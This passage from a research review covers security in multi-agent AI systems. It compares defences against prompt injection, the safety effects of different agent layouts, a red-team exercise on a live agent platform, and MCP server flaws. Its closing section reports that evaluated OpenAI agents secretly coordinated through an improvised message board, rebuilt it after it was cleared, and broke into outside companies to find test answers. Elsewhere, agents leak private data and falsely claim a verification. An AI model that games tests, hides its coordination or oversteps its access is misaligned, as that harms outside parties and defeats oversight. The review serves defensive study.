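Rahman and colleagues tested four defences. *React-sandwich* repeats reminders in the prompt not to follow injected instructions. *LlamaFirewall* checks each proposed tool call, and *ToolSafe* checks it against the interaction history. *IntegrityGuard*, the researchers' own design, reads each specialist's full record and blocks its output if, for instance, it contradicts what the tools returned. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of attack requests that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of legitimate requests the system handled properly.

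| Defence | Single specialist | Collusion | Shared context | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 100 | 68.7 / 98.0 | 70.7 / 97.3 | 60.4 / 100 |
| React-sandwich | 56.7 / 100 | 63.3 / 98.0 | 68.0 / 98.0 | 68.8 / 100 |
| LlamaFirewall | 32.7 / 70.0 | 44.0 / 72.7 | 50.0 / 80.0 | 39.6 / 69.6 |
| ToolSafe | 46.7 / 92.7 | 63.3 / 93.3 | 68.0 / 96.0 | 64.6 / 91.2 |
| IntegrityGuard | 25.3 / 67.3 | 12.0 / 60.0 | 4.7 / 67.3 | 8.2 / 88.1 |

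IntegrityGuard stopped the most attacks, but in three of the four columns it also disrupted about a third or more of legitimate business. When a specialist understated risk, half of the attacks still succeeded under IntegrityGuard, compared with 36% under LlamaFirewall. The delayed column is the least reliable. Its trigger fired on only every third request, leaving about 16 attack requests per scenario, and React-sandwich's apparent harm amounts to four extra successful attacks. LlamaFirewall's 39.6% also conflicts with the paper's results for the three delayed scenarios, which average 14.1%.

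The harm amplification score, which divides global harm by local harm, is a poor guide to how well these defences work. When the financial analyst reported a false share price, IntegrityGuard cut the score from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm stayed at 0.55 and local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Local harm probably rose because IntegrityGuard replaces a suspicious output with a blocking message, which also differs from the clean output. Part of the improvement is real, since the deviation of the other agents fell from 0.39 to 0.19. If local harm had stayed at 0.16, that would have lowered the score to about 2.2. The rest of the drop comes from the rise in local harm.

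In the same scenario, LlamaFirewall reduced successful attacks from 44% to 30%, but the score rose to 4.38. Success rates and global harm are worth reporting separately, because this ratio can worsen even when a system becomes safer, or improve without any gain in safety.

### The same request in different layouts

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, varied the system's layout, which Rahman and colleagues kept fixed. They compared a single agent that has every tool with 12 multi-agent designs, with a malicious user making the same harmful requests of each. The requests came from adapted versions of three benchmarks built for single agents: BrowserART (100 harmful tasks in a web browser), RedCode-Gen (160 harmful coding tasks) and OS-Harm (44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer).

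Some designs have an orchestrator and one executor. Others divide the tools among specialists. In the browser, for example, one agent might only click and another only fill in forms. Specialists can form a *star*, where all messages go through the orchestrator, a *chain*, where each agent passes its output to the next, or a *mesh*, where any agent can hand work to any other. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in eight of the 13 configurations.

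| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
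| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Among the layouts with four specialists, the star was the most dangerous in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two settings. With the single agent as the baseline, the highest amplification ratio is 3.8 in the browser, 4.5 in coding and 3.5 on the desktop, but the lowest in the browser is 0.3. This baseline corresponds to merging the reader and executor into one agent, so the ratios don't measure trust.

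Hagag and colleagues suggest that the layouts differ in how much of the request each agent sees. A specialist that receives an order to click a button isn't told what the click is for. In the browser, the system refused 75% of harmful requests at the planning stage with a single agent, but only 40% with two specialists. In the mesh, where every agent sees the whole goal, it refused 78%. The coding chain, which runs from design through coding and review to testing, refused only 8% at that stage, possibly because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

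That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a single executor halved the risk in the browser and raised it in coding. In a summary of their work, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) say they expected at least the direction of the effects to be the same across settings, and still can't fully explain why it wasn't. The layouts also differ in several ways at once. The star has an orchestrator that the chain and mesh lack, and each layout gives its agents different information.

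Shared memory, which let every agent see the full history of actions and reasoning, had no consistent effect either. The share of harmful coding tasks completed rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star layout but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh layout. According to the paper, two of six combinations were worse with shared memory, one was better and three were unaffected, but according to the summary, four were modestly worse.

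The disagreement reflects how small these effects are. On the desktop, one task is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a single agent and a star layout with four specialists differ by only two tasks. AI models also did the scoring, and a spot check of a tenth of the logs found that 7% of those scores were wrong. A gap of two or three points therefore means little, though these problems can't explain the large jumps in the browser and in coding.

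Testers who measure only usefulness would miss the danger. Compared with the single agent, the browser system with two specialists completed slightly more legitimate tasks (95% versus 93%) but almost four times as many harmful ones.

### The model may matter more than the layout

The paper states that most multi-agent configurations were more vulnerable than a single agent. This is clearly true for GPT-4o. A count of its results for 12 multi-agent designs in three settings shows that harmful completions rose in 27 of the 36 cases, stayed the same in two and fell in seven.

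For GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Hagag and colleagues ran in all three settings, the same count gives 12 increases, 20 ties and four decreases. None of the increases exceeded 4.5 points. As a single agent, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks in the browser or in coding, so its rate there could not decrease. On the desktop it completed 11.4% as a single agent, and four of the multi-agent designs had a lower rate, four had a higher rate and four had the same rate.

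The layout mattered much more for older or less carefully trained models. Dividing the browser tools between two specialists raised harmful completions from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B, but from 1% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model can recognise a harmful request from a fragment, the system's safety evidently depends much less on how its designer arranges the agents. This pattern rests mainly on the browser tasks, since only two models ran the coding tasks and three ran the desktop tasks.

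All of these requests came from a malicious user. Different layouts might do better when the attack comes from text hidden in a web page or from an agent the attacker controls. The evidence on those attacks comes from a benchmark that has no single-agent baseline.

### Frameworks and types of attack

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents with 300 attacks of six types, including direct and indirect prompt injection, false claims of authority and agents that sabotage the work. It covered ten models and two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and gave each system a safety score out of 100, where higher is safer.

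They report that CrewAI was safer, and suggest that this is because it assigns tasks to agents in advance. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the difference. It scored 76.9 in CrewAI's version with an orchestrator and 91.5 in its sequential version, compared with 32.3 and 13.9 in the AutoGen counterparts, largely because it refused so many requests. The table shows averages for the models that ran in both frameworks, with and without Llama-3.1-8B.

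| Average safety score | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| With an orchestrator, seven models | 31.1 | 37.1 |
| With an orchestrator, without Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Agents in fixed order, seven models | 20.2 | 36.0 |
| Agents in fixed order, without Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3 | 26.7 |

Without Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage disappears for systems with an orchestrator and shrinks from about 16 points to about five for those without one. The choice of framework may therefore matter in some layouts, but less than the overall averages suggest.

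The type of attack made a larger difference. In AutoGen, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.4% of attempts when an orchestrator ran the team and in 56.4% when the agents took turns. For direct injection, the figures were 81.8% and 78.6%. An orchestrator seems to protect against instructions that arrive in a tool's output but not against instructions the user types. The orchestrator may keep comparing the work with the user's request, which helps only if the request itself is benign.

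### Groups and individuals with the same budget

A group of agents can also look more capable than one agent because it does more work. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 while studying groups of agents that search software for security flaws, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the experiment, 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects. Other agents worked independently, each on its own part of the code.

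| Model | Flaws found by the group | Flaws found by independent agents | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 266 | 21 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 14 | 3 |

The ratio of almost 13 for Mythos Preview overstates the benefit of working together, because the groups used far more tokens (the units of text that models process) and about half of what the Mythos group found lay outside the code that the independent agents had to search. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, after adjusting for tokens, the groups and the individual agents found similar numbers of flaws. The groups also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent Mythos agents had found, and 11 of the 14 that the Opus agents had.

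The experiment shows how a baseline that ignores effort can produce a ratio of 13 even when the interaction between agents adds little or nothing. An attacker with a fixed budget would have had no clear reason to prefer the group. The experiment can't show that groups are as secure as individuals, because it measured skill at one easily divided task and nobody attacked the agents.

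## Experiments that restrict the connections between components

A defence that narrows a connection also tests that connection's effect on risk. If the models stay the same and attacks succeed less often, the connection contributed to the risk. Cutting the link between the reader and the executor would stop the attack, but it would also stop every legitimate request from the reader. Experiments therefore need to measure the useful work that remains as well as the fall in risk. In the HARP finance system, IntegrityGuard disrupted up to 40% of legitimate requests.

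### Four defences in one system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 routes for injecting instructions and tried 50 texts on each. Three routes go through the user's input, four through tools, and four through messages between agents. The other three disrupt the orchestrator's coordination, for example by making it send a task to the wrong agent. They counted an attempt as successful if the targeted agent did something outside its permitted scope.

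The defences work as follows:

- *Message signing with provenance*: every message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its author, its task and the agents that contributed earlier. Receivers quarantine unsigned messages.
- *Boundary checks*: software inspects whatever enters or leaves an agent. It looks for the wrong structure, for instructions where there should be data, and for excessive length.
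- *Role-limited tools*: the infrastructure, rather than the prompt, determines which tools an agent can call. The retrieval agent can't run code, and the code agent can't open the compliance database.
- *Anomaly detection*: a monitor compares messages with a map of the expected traffic and flags unusual recipients, volumes, content or sequences.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column, calculated from the others, weights each category by its number of routes.

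| Defence | User input | Tools | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

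Paul and Nandy put the final figure at 4.2%, but their category results average 3.2%. Either way, the drop is large and close to what we would expect from the separate results. If each defence stopped the same share of attacks regardless of which others were in place, the four together would leave 4.1%.

The researchers tested each defence alone and then all four together. They never removed just one from the full set, so the results don't show which defences it could do without. With anomaly detection alone, 4.5% of attacks on the orchestrator succeeded, compared with 3.4% with the full set, a difference of fewer than two attempts in 150.

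The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to the signatures or the boundary checks, although they did revise texts that failed against the warnings in the prompts. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. The starting rates are pessimistic, because each is the highest that any of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) produced on that route.

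Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts both with and without the boundary checks, which is hard to explain because the checks inspect those messages.

Limiting each agent to the tools for its role blocked every attempt to call a tool outside that role, but 26% of injections still succeeded. An agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use, as the executor does when it runs an injected command.

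The four defences added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message workflow, or 4.7% of its running time. The instruction detector in the boundary checks had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a 15-message workflow has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy did not measure how many tasks the protected system completed.

### What a signature proves

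Signing cut successful attacks through messages between agents by 91%. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, which is true of messages inserted or altered in transit. But if a malicious invoice misleads the agent that reads it, the system still signs that agent's harmful request. The signature proves who sent the request, but not that the agent was acting for the company. The 14 routes include attacks by a compromised agent, which this explanation doesn't cover.

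*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two situations separately. In the system it studied, an orchestrator reads a user's request and lists the mandatory requirements. Each requirement is listed with an exact quotation from the request and a condition that software can test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Software signs the list. Two worker agents then propose settings, another agent merges the proposals, and software tests the result against the list. If the result fails, the merging agent gets one chance to repair it, and the system refuses to act if the repaired result also fails.

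A decision was unsafe if the system carried it out even though it broke one of the user's original requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks with an unsafe decision, first with an unsigned list and then with a signed one. Qwen3-8B was tested on 48 tasks and the other models on 36.

| Model | No attack | List altered in transit | Text added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 / 14.6 | 79.2 / 0 | 41.7 / 37.5 |
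| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 / 11.1 | 50.0 / 0 | 80.6 / 63.9 |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7 / 16.7 | 91.7 / 0 | 100 / 97.2 |

In the middle column, an intermediary weakened or deleted a requirement after the orchestrator had written the list. When the list was unsigned, the software checked the decision against the altered list and approved it. A signature let the software detect the change and reject the list. The rates for signed lists are zero because of the cryptography, so only the unsigned rates measure how much the system depended on that connection.

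The last column shows the results when the attacker added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads, for instance to withdraw a requirement. The orchestrator included the change in its list, and the software signed it. In this test, every unsafe decision with a signed list began with a list that was already corrupt when the software signed it. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between 80.6% and 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b to variation in the models' later responses. The signature can't explain the gap, because the signed and unsigned lists were identical.

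Signing stopped the tampering from succeeding, but the system also completed no tasks, because it refused to act whenever the list had been altered. An attacker who can change messages can therefore still halt such a system.

Even without an attack, replacing plain, unchecked structured messages with signed lists lowered the share of tasks completed correctly from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b. Unsigned lists gave exactly the same results, so the loss came from compiling and checking the lists rather than from signing them. The gpt-oss-20b model didn't produce a usable list in eight of its 36 tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 43.8% of tasks correctly with or without the lists, but the lists cut its unsafe decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%.

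Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing, including one for requirements that the list had missed. In a replay of the recorded runs, these checks blocked every unsafe decision caused by the added text. They also refused 45.8% of legitimate requests on Qwen3-8B, 11.1% on gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% on gemma-4-12b. Correct completions fell by only 8.3, 2.8 and 0 percentage points, because most of the refused requests would not have ended in a correct decision. These are best-case results, since the researchers based some of the checks' word lists on the attack texts.

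### Keeping track of where a request began

A record of a request's origin has to survive summarising and delegation, because either step can break the link between the reader's request and the invoice. Yang and colleagues observe that a whole run can become unsafe even when each exchange is valid by itself, because a later decision is made without information about the origin or purpose of what it acts on.

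Summarising can lose information even without an attacker. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a model compressed the orchestrator's free-text instructions to 120 words or fewer before passing them on. The rate of unsafe decisions on Qwen3-8B rose from 62.5% to 75.0%, an increase of six tasks. With structured messages instead of free text, the rate stayed at 56.2%.

A record of where information came from is safer if the agents don't have to maintain it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* proposes SEAgent, in which software builds a graph of each run, adding an arrow whenever a tool returns data to an agent or one agent messages another. Rules then forbid certain paths, such as any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

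Suppose an agent reads a text message that tells it to have a settings agent uninstall an app. The graph shows a path from the message through both agents to the uninstall tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. The call stays blocked even if the agents reword the request, because the rule applies to the path, not the text.

SEAgent blocked all the attacks in its benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other, lost up to 34% of task success in the same evaluation. The results depend on the labels, however. SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, so it would allow a path from an outside source wrongly labelled as trusted. If a company labels email as unfiltered, the rule would stop an assistant from paying an invoice that arrived by email. The company could have the system ask the user in such cases,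 but this would interrupt the user more often.

Designers can also limit which agents may call each other during a task. The reader does not need to call the executor to summarise an invoice, so the system could disable that call until the task is over. Yang and colleagues cite work by Jha, Triedman and colleagues on control-flow hijacking as evidence that a system can restrict such calls while it runs.

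Restricting which tool calls a system can make doesn't stop an attacker from changing the values passed in those calls. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates this on CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so that outside text can't change the plan. In the demonstration, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID. CaMeL followed its plan and gave the attacker access.

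### Guarding some channels and not others

Checking every message takes a lot of resources, so a designer may want to know which connections matter most. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) treated each channel between agents as a possible entry point for an attack. Their main test used a customer-service system that decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs. They replaced the messages on one channel with plausible but false information and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct outcome into a wrong one. The most dangerous 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

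To predict which channels these would be, Li and colleagues measured each channel's position in the network. They also removed each channel, or replaced its messages with empty filler, and recorded how much accuracy fell on ordinary tasks. With the removal test added to the network measures, the top-ranked fifth of channels covered 14.3 percentage points more of the successful attacks. With the filler test added, it covered 19.4 points more. The channels that mattered most for ordinary tasks therefore tended to be the ones where false information did the most harm, so removing them as a defence would also lower accuracy on those tasks.

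The researchers instead placed a detector on selected channels. It checked whether the receiver's other evidence supported each message and replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder.

| Channels guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, ranked most critical | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Putting detectors on the right fifth of the channels was almost as effective as putting them on every channel, and it interfered less with ordinary work. But even with a detector on every channel, about two-thirds of attacks got through, so the detector itself limited protection more than its placement did.

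The ranking also helps attackers. In another test, the defender guarded the two top-ranked channels and the attacker corrupted three channels. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which channels had guards succeeded in 9.2% of cases. One who knew both avoided the guarded channels and succeeded in 58.3%. Guarding two of the top four channels, chosen at random before each run, lowered the better-informed attacker's success rate to 47.8% but raised the other attacker's to 12.8%.

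This is a measured example of a general weakness that Yang and colleagues found in their review of defences: blocking one step of an attack can leave other paths to the same harm open. An attack may enter through a document, persist in shared memory and gain authority when one agent delegates to another. If the company blocked messages from the reader to the executor but let both use the same task list, the reader could still leave an instruction for the executor there.

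### Permissions that depend on a trust score

Role-limited tools give an agent the same permissions however it behaves. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* proposes permissions that lapse when an agent's trust score falls. The score covers five kinds of trust: whether the agent's claims are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is socially accountable, and whether it meets institutional rules. After each interaction, the agent passes or fails a check of each kind. Recent checks count for more, and in the paper's simulation a failure counts three times as much as a pass. An agent that passes a share *r* of its checks eventually settles at a score of

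r ÷ (r + 3(1 − r))

A pass rate of 90% gives 0.75, and one of 30% gives 0.13.

The controller then combines the five scores into one. Low reliability lowers the scores for the kinds of trust that depend on it, and the lowest of the five scores has the most influence on the combined score. An agent holds a permission only while the combined score, and any individual scores that the permission requires, are above set thresholds. The controller recalculates the scores at every step, so an agent can't keep a permission on the basis of past good behaviour alone.

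The main theorem shows that an agent loses its high-risk permissions if its claims become unreliable enough, however cooperative it seems. The theorem assumes that every kind of trust has an informative check, that the designer knows how the kinds depend on each other, and that the compromise lowers a score. The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee. A reader that has summarised a thousand invoices correctly and then passes on one malicious request would still have an excellent score when the executor ran the command. The controller would also have to suspend the reader's permission to send requests, since the executor would have done nothing to lose its own permissions.

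The paper tested the method only in a numerical simulation of one agent, using random passes and failures instead of a language model. At step 80, the agent's reliability dropped from about 90% to 30% while its cooperation stayed at 93%. The agent then lost its permission after an average of 3.1 steps (median two).

That speed may be a problem, because an honest agent that failed a few checks in a row might lose its permission too. With the simulation's settings, two failed checks at that point would lower a score only from about 0.75 to 0.68. If this was enough to cancel the permission, the combined score had probably been close to its threshold of 0.55 while the agent was still honest. The paper doesn't report how often honest agents lost permission, so the amount of useful work lost is unknown.

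### Stopping an attack and repairing the damage

Suppose the company discovers the malicious invoice and disconnects the reader. By then, the reader may have saved a false bank account number in shared memory, the executor may have created a login for the attacker, and the orchestrator may have approved a payment. Disconnecting the reader doesn't undo any of these. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish containment, which stops an attack from spreading, from recovery. To recover, the company has to trace everything that derived from the invoice, revoke the resulting permissions, repair the stored data and verify that the system is sound again. This is another reason to record where information came from, since the company needs that record to trace the false account number.

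Researchers have studied recovery much less than prevention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Rollback can't undo actions outside the system, such as a payment that has already gone through.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that backups the agent could reach were enough to repair ordinary corruption, but not an attack that also destroyed the backups. With protected storage, the system recovered from all eight attacks tested, but every successful restoration in that test also erased the one legitimate update the researchers had made since the backup. In ordinary use, the median session changed one stored item, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items depending on the kind of work.

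## Red-teaming and incidents in deployed systems

Most of the rates reported so far come from systems that researchers built to attack. In 2026, similar failures appeared on platforms and servers that organisations were using. These cases show that a mechanism works outside small test systems, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the systems in which nothing went wrong. They also seldom show what one agent would have done alone, since hardly anyone runs that comparison after an incident.

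### Staged attacks on a live platform

In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human users. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, had persistent memory, and were activated by a timer every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay each other and trade goods. Unlike the agents in most experiments, which have no shared history, they had built up weeks of conversations and reputations by the time of the exercise.

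The platform already had some safeguards. Agents voted each other's posts up or down, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited how often they could use their tools.

The researchers identified four network-level risks and staged an attack for each. The table separates their actions from what the agents then did without further prompting.

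| Risk | What the researchers did | What the agents did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Propagation*: an attack passes from agent to agent | Sent one agent a message that asked for its user's private wallet data and told it to forward the request | Sent the data and chose the next target themselves | All six agents in the test group |
| *Amplification*: a false claim gathers support | Got one agent to accuse another falsely, and nudged a few more to vote and comment | Joined in, some with invented details | 299 comments from 42 agents |
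| *Trust capture*: the attacker controls the agents that others ask for confirmation | Registered three agents that vouched for each other and asked for information for a fake audit | Checked with the fake agents, then complied | "Many" agents, with no count |
| *Invisibility*: no single agent can see where a request began | Asked one agent to question another under a pretext | Wrote its own questionnaire, which didn't mention the attacker | Two agents and four kinds of personal data |

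The forwarded message came back to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. The loop used over 100 model calls, which the victims' users paid for. No agent in the group refused the message, and it stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

However, each agent passed the message to only one other. In the spread threshold, *k* was 1 and *p* appeared to be 1, so the attack continued without multiplying. Six agents complying in a row doesn't establish that *p* is 1, because if each agent had a 60% chance of complying, all six would still comply in about 5% of attempts. The test also doesn't show how other agents on the platform would have responded to the message.

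The false accusation reached more agents, but the agent that posted it wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. The researchers had nudged some of those 41, so the pile-on was only partly spontaneous. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The fake audit worked on agents that were trying to be careful. One victim received messages from all three fake agents within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which could affect everything it did afterwards. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs had no record of it.

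Asking several sources for confirmation helps only if they are independent. If an honest agent confirms a false request 10% of the time (an invented figure), three independent honest agents would all confirm it 0.1% of the time. If one attacker controls all three, they will confirm it every time. Some agents on the platform did reject agreement as proof.

In the last attack, the intermediary collected details of a person's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact over five messages, and passed them to the attacker. The person's agent never dealt with the attacker, and the intermediary's own user didn't know it was gathering the data. The same loss of origin lets the reader's request reach the executor as if it were the company's own.

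Microsoft Research's conclusion that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of these attacks is too strong. A tester could send a single agent the wallet request from an unfamiliar sender and see whether it complies. If it did, the disclosure would be an inherited failure, and the network would explain only the spread. The attack through an intermediary lacks a similar comparison because the researchers didn't have the attacker ask the victim directly. If the victim would have given the information to anyone who asked politely, the intermediary hid the attacker but provided no extra access.

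### Defences that nobody planned

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents picked up the same norms before anyone attacked them.

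The researchers don't report success rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Repeated exposure to the same attacks may also have made the agents harder to fool. The defence wasn't entirely spontaneous, since the staged attacks had prompted the discussion that the manifesto consolidated.

The warnings spread through the same forum as the false accusation, so limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, as Microsoft Research recommends, would slow down warnings as well as attacks. Microsoft Research also recommends quarantining messages that seem to be spreading by themselves and keeping logs that trace a request across agents. Those logs would address invisibility, because finding where a request started requires seeing its whole path.

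### Old flaws in the servers that agents use

Agents often reach tools and data through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and they may delegate work to each other through a separate protocol, such as Agent2Agent (A2A). In the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026), independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. An attacker could therefore enter through one protocol, exploit the trust between them, and gain abilities that only the other provides.

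*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes an attack that moves between protocols. Text in a document leads an agent to call a tool that can reach an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first and then deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Safeguards that cover each protocol separately would not address this attack.

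In October, Mohiuddin announced that several organisations had fixed flaws he had reported. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five of them had made the same type of mistake, known as *server-side request forgery*. Their servers took a web address or path from an agent and contacted it without checking where it led, so anyone who could steer the agent could get the server to contact systems inside the organisation's network.

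Unlike the others, a sixth flaw, at the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a query that the server sends, according to *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026).

| Organisation | Flaw | Severity and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google (database tools) | Followed redirects without checking the destination | 8.0 out of 10; version 1.5.0 checks addresses against lists |
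| JPMorgan Chase (documentation search) | One of two tools fetched any address it received | Medium; fixed |
| Weaviate (module for Google services) | Settings allowed arbitrary destinations | Fixed; now contacts only Google's hosts |
| DINUM, France's digital directorate (open data) | Same type of flaw | Fixed |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | Same type of flaw | Fixed |
| Rapid7 (data export) | Let attackers insert data into a query | 2.7 out of 10; fixed in September |

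Five US federal servers, one of which handles Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in early October, according to Mohiuddin.

The published descriptions of these flaws don't support some press reports that present them all as agents infecting each other. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* states that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. But the entry for Google's flaw in the US national vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), describes a fault in how the server handles redirects, which involves no second agent. An attacker could trigger it with a malicious prompt or by sending the server a request directly. Google's severity rating assumes that the attacker needs no privileges, so the flaw didn't depend on the server trusting agents more than other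 senders.

By those descriptions, all six are conventional software flaws. For example, Mohiuddin wrote that JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The bank's version had one tool that checked addresses against an approved list and another that did not. The flaw was at the trust boundary between an agent and a tool, but the fix was to validate the input, as it would have been for any web server. None of the listed fixes changed how agents treat each other's messages.

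The delegation step in Mohiuddin's papers is the part that depends on trust between agents. The French article mentions proof-of-concept attacks that used it, but the June draft leaves movement across protocols for further analysis. The draft also notes that Mohiuddin had tested his flaw scanner only on purpose-built examples, not on servers in use. The October disclosures are therefore good evidence that attackers can reach old vulnerabilities through agents, but they provide little evidence of how readily one agent obeys another across protocols.

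According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also researched attacks on MCP, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since the first step in Mohiuddin's own account is an injected instruction. A separate name would be useful if crossing between protocols itself weakened a defence, for instance if an agent refused a command that arrived through MCP but carried it out when another agent delegated it through A2A. Testing this would require sending the same command by two routes and comparing the results, as researchers tried to do in earlier experiments.

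Mohiuddin's better argument is that the flaw recurs. In May he predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake, and five of them did. This suggests that developers tend to treat what an agent sends to a tool as already checked. But he chose which servers to examine, and we don't know how many were sound, so we can't tell whether the mistake is more common in MCP servers than in ordinary web software, where developers have made it for decades.

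### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to their test, and no attacker had planted an instruction.

OpenAI had meant most agents in training and evaluation to work in isolation, although it let some delegate tasks to others. It also gave agents access to an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first communication through this service to May. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that some tasks at that time were accidentally impossible. One needed files that were available only online, and another needed a file that staff had forgotten to upload. A stuck agent reasoned that an agent elsewhere might be able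 to upload what it needed. Agents found that they could leave files on the software service for each other to read, and they began using it as a message board.

OpenAI had two early chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Then, in early July, an outage led OpenAI to discover that agents had compromised the software service. It cleared the board and fixed the flaw they had used. Two days later, the agents had rebuilt the board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

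Reports differ on whether OpenAI recognised the first board when it cleared it. Afterwards, the agents coordinated more aggressively and looked for the answers in outside systems. They got into Hugging Face, a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs, and a user's account at another service. OpenAI didn't realise that its evaluation had caused the Hugging Face breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

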